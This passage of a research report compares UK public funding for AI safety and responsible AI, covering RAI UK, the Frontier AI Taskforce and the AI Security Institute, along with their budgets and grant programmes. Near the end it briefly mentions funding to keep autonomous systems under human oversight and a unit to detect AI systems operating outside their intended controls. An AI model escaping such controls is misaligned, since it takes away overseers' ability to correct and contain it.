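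The overlap doesn't establish that RAI UK persuaded the committee, because the inquiry received over 70 written submissions and liability is a common concern among people who work on AI law. RAI UK's clearest connection to the report is through the committee's special adviser, Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham, who had led an RAI UK-funded project to get protections against discrimination into European technical standards for AI. This funding doesn't make Yeung a representative of RAI UK, but it does make the committee's report a less independent check on the programme than it might seem.

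### When the programme ends

RAI UK's funding should run until 31 March 2028, the end date in the University of Cambridge's (2022) listing of the original call. UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* allows those projects up to 47 months from 1 May 2024, with no extensions, which fits that date. In its 2024 announcement, UKRI said the programme "will run for four years", which gives about the same date if the four years start from the announcement. Counted from RAI UK's start in May 2023, the four years would end in 2027, before the keystone projects do.

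RAI UK's plans for 2026 lean towards getting AI into use. They include a pilot of responsible AI adoption in an NHS integrated care system, more support for the network of over 60 NHS "AI champions", and a programme to turn research into companies, with a target of seven funded start-ups. The original call asked for both wider adoption and better systems, so these plans are within the terms of the award, but they shift the balance towards adoption.

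RAI UK has no apparent direct successor yet. UKRI's current AI strategy commits £1.6 billion over four years and includes responsible AI among its six priorities, according to Granted AI's *UK 40m fundamental AI research lab applications open 2026* (2026), a page on a grant-listing site. Some of that money could pay for RAI UK's work to continue after March 2028, but UKRI does not appear to have promised the consortium any of it.

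## The package beside the Taskforce's £100 million

Seven weeks before Smith's speech, the government had promised an initial £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce. That money and the £54 million package both related to AI safety, but they paid for different work. The Taskforce's purpose also changed considerably during 2023.

### How the purpose of the £100 million changed

Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan announced the Taskforce's £100 million on 24 April. Ministers wanted the UK to have its own "sovereign" capability in foundation models and wanted public services to use them. Foundation models, such as the LLMs behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would invest the money "in foundation model infrastructure and public service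 procurement", with the first pilots in public services expected within six months. Donelan promised that the unit would prioritise safety and reliability, but one reason she gave was that people and businesses would then adopt the technology with confidence.

Sunak (2023) put more emphasis on safety in *PM London Tech Week speech*, which opened the event on 12 June. He presented the same £100 million as money for "cutting edge safety research" and said the UK was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He gave no figures for other governments. The claim may well have been true, since few of them had a budget for AI safety, but the April plans make it hard to count the whole £100 million as safety funding.

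Six days later the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the Taskforce's chair. On 7 September it renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, and the Taskforce now described its mission as building a research team to evaluate their risks.

In a ministerial statement of 19 September, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023), the government still expected the Taskforce to strengthen UK AI capability and develop public sector uses for frontier models, as well as doing safety research. At a later hearing, published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee suggested to the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, that policy had started with the opportunities and moved towards safety and risk once the Taskforce existed.

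### Two separate sums

The £54 million came from two UKRI schemes, not from the Taskforce's £100 million. In UKRI's announcement, Smith called the package "a substantial investment" in safe and responsible AI, "complementing our existing work", and gave the Taskforce as an example of that work. The two sums can therefore be added, giving £154 million, though about £6 million of that is probably the universities' own contribution to RAI UK.

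| | Taskforce, £100 million | UKRI package, £54 million |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the money | DSIT, with a chair reporting to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary | UKRI, through EPSRC and Innovate UK |
| Choice of recipients | The Taskforce hired staff and picked partners | Applicants competed for grants |
| Period | No end date given for the initial sum | Three months for the business studies, five years for RAI UK |
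| Main risks | Dangers from the most capable models, such as help with cyber or biological attacks | Unfair, opaque or unreliable AI in everyday use; the net-zero projects had another purpose |
| Access to companies' models | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised early or priority access | None announced |

The difference in control is a little smaller than it first looked. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised the unit "delegated authority" so that it could decide quickly, as the Covid Vaccine Taskforce had. But the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that it was part of DSIT and under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department. DSIT's most senior official remained answerable for the spending. Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies, agreed to sell holdings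 in firms that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

The Taskforce chose its partners directly, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks, and the security firm Trail of Bits. Other organisations could offer help, but the progress report contains no call for proposals like UKRI's. Direct selection was much faster. Hogarth's team had researchers and partners in place after 11 weeks, while RAI UK's three keystone projects began a year after the consortium did. But UKRI's procedure gave outside experts a say in who received the money.

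Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023 that the Taskforce was spending its money mainly on recruiting expert AI researchers (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, remarked that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them". Hogarth answered that the Taskforce had ten people with real frontier expertise so far, and that it was competing with private employers who offered ten times as much.

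The companies' promise of access mattered as much as the money for this kind of work. Without it, outside researchers can usually test a closed model only after its release, when users can already use any dangerous ability it has. UKRI could pay academics to study AI, but its grants did not give them access to unreleased models.

### How much of the package fits its label

Counting by subject, RAI UK's £31 million and BridgeAI's £2 million are the parts that fit the "trustworthy and secure" label:

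£31m + £2m = £33m, or 61% of £54m.

If the £31 million includes the universities' share, the public money comes to about £27 million out of £48 million, or 56%. Noble's fellowship, which is partly about trustworthy AI, would raise either figure somewhat, but UKRI does not say how the £8 million is split between the two fellows. So "trustworthy" fairly describes rather more than half the package.

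The word "secure" is harder to justify because security was not the main subject of any of the four parts. UKRI did include it among the qualities that RAI UK and the business studies should consider.

None of the £54 million was set aside for the safety of frontier models. RAI UK could choose to fund such work, and its AdSoLve project, on LLMs in medicine and law, comes closest. AdSoLve deals with the same broad type of model as the Taskforce but addresses different dangers, such as a misleading summary of a court case. Even if all of its roughly £3.5 million counted as frontier safety, that would be about 6% of the package.

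A strict count would not treat all of the Taskforce's £100 million as safety funding either. Ministers did not say, in April or in September, how the money was divided among safety research, national capability and public services. Comparing £100 million for "frontier safety" with £33 million for "responsible AI" therefore probably overstates the gap, though Hogarth's early spending suggests that safety was the priority.

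### The dispute over what to fund

Some critics thought the government was paying too much attention to extreme risks and too little to harms that AI was already causing. At the September hearing, Harding pointed out that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. The board had AI researchers and senior national security officials, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Harding contrasted this with the inquiry that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired, which led to Britain's law on embryo research. She also doubted that a team from a single discipline could design good safeguards.

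Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, supported the Taskforce but was uneasy about parts of its approach. He told the peers that technical solutions do not work on their own, and gave Wikipedia as an example of a system people can generally rely on because of its editors and their procedures. He also asked why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence.

Hogarth answered that it was "a sequencing challenge". He said experts were warning about cyber and biological attacks, and a new team trying to do everything at once would achieve nothing. He added that national security failures hurt ordinary people too, as when the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 disrupted over 80 NHS trusts and caused £90 million of damage. On the board's membership, he pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, and said more members would follow.

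The answer about WannaCry is good because it shows that "extreme" and "everyday" harms are less separate than people sometimes assume in this argument. The answer about the board is weaker, since a GP can report what happens in a surgery but does not replace an ethicist or a representative of people AI has treated unfairly.

Donelan set out the government's position in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe* on 30 October, just before the first global AI Safety Summit. She accepted that some risks were "causing harm today", while others were uncertain. She said Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social effects of AI, would lead the Taskforce's work on societal impacts. The Taskforce had also brought in the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help develop social evaluations of models. UKRI had just given RAI UK its award too, so the government had not ignored present harms.

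In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) found that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), an article from a British society for technology lawyers, the committee wanted more effort on near-term security and societal risks. It also wanted more on the opportunities, so its report only partly supports the critics worried about fairness and ethics.

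The UK government, apparently replying to the committee, defended its "pro-innovation pro-safety approach" and cited support from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' support is weak evidence that the balance was right, because the Taskforce existed partly to check their models.

Hogarth thought AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated", and told the peers that the usual academic route would not fix this because leading researchers had left universities for companies that could give them enough data and computing power. As a result, the companies were testing their own systems, or "marking their own homework". Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, agreed that most of the cutting-edge work was in industrial laboratories and that "we cannot do what we have always done to tackle it".

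The argument applies to RAI UK, though neither was attacking it. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes openly available models, told the same hearing that GPT-4 had cost around $100 million to train and develop. That is about three times what UKRI had agreed to pay RAI UK over five years. A university consortium on that budget could not build such a model to study it, and nobody had promised it access to one before release.

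Brooks also made the best argument for studying AI in use, which is that much of the risk depends on where people use a model. Safety means something different in an NHS chatbot than in a social media feature. He expected most uses to need small models rather than the largest ones. Stability AI had a commercial interest in that view, but his point about context is still sound. Lawrence added that a central expert team learns quickly but struggles to spread what it knows, whereas people close to the work understand the problem they are trying to solve.

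The Taskforce's recruitment also suggests that universities had enough of the right people. Its research director, Yarin Gal, came from Oxford and kept a post there, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan its research. They needed access and computing power, which the Taskforce could offer.

The two kinds of research answer different questions, such as whether an unreleased model can help plan a cyberattack and whether jurors misunderstand a facial recognition match, so neither can replace the other. The main disagreement is over how much of each to fund. That depends largely on how likely someone thinks catastrophic harm is, and how soon, which neither the Taskforce nor its critics could measure in 2023.

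### From Taskforce to AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. By its third progress report, in early 2024, it had begun testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before release. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is still part of DSIT.

The Institute now funds outside researchers as well. In May 2024 Donelan announced a programme on "systemic" AI safety, meaning the resilience of the society and infrastructure around AI systems. Its budget was up to £8.5 million (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). The programme opened that October in partnership with EPSRC and Innovate UK, the two parts of UKRI that had delivered the £54 million (UK government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*).

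UKRI's two bodies ran the assessment. More than 150 reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel judged those, and AISI made the final choice. It picked 20 projects, with grants of up to £200,000 each, so this round cost at most £4 million. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the winners, and several have links to the 2023 package or its follow-up:

- Gina Neff, RAI UK's deputy head, for a project on AI risks in the workplace
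- Michael Bronstein, one of the two Turing fellows, for work with Canadian partners on AI agents and the truthfulness of information
- Newton's Tree, a winner in BridgeAI's second stage, for work on the oversight of LLMs in clinics

Many of the subjects, such as privacy, misinformation and the training of workers, would also have suited RAI UK. Despite its early focus on national security, the Institute evidently funded research on everyday harms, though on a small scale. It does not seem to have set up a joint programme with RAI UK.

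AISI's other grants are closer to its original work. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million Challenge Fund for questions such as how to prevent misuse and keep autonomous systems under human oversight. The larger Alignment Project pays for research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend. By February 2026 it had £27 million available and had made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries. Its backers include UKRI, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project's fund is slightly bigger than UKRI's original £25 million grant to RAI UK, but some of its money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

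The technical problem remains unsolved. On 30 November 2026 the Institute published its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This supports Hogarth's case that the subject needed more money, but it also means three and a half years of funding have not produced dependable safeguards.

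### The two streams in late 2026

The planned budgets for UKRI and AISI in the table come from DSIT (2025). UKRI's AI figure comes from a government release republished by UKPOL, and RAI UK's figure is the amount in the original call.

| Planned public funding | 2026–27 | 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI, all subjects | £9,220m | £38,586m |
| UKRI, directly on AI | – | £1,600m |
| AISI | £60m | £240m |
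| RAI UK | £5m | £10m, ending in March 2028 |

AISI was therefore due to receive 12 times as much as RAI UK this year. DSIT had planned to give it £60 million a year, down from £66 million in 2025–26, which would maintain its current operations but not allow for inflation.

In the October 2026 Budget, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, without saying over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If all of it arrives by March 2030, AISI's four-year total will rise by half, to £360 million.

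These plans roughly match an earlier promise. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (February 2024) put government funding for the Institute at £400 million to the end of the decade. The £66 million for 2025–26, the £240 million for the next four years and the Taskforce's initial £100 million add up to £406 million, excluding the new money.

UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI is far larger than AISI's increased budget, but it covers the whole field, including basic research and business projects. It is unclear how much will go to responsible AI. Comparing the two would count general AI research as research on making AI safe, which is also the problem with the £54 million.

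Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The Budget also included £165 million for biosecurity. The Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. That is twice RAI UK's annual funding from UKRI, but far more of the new money still goes to security.
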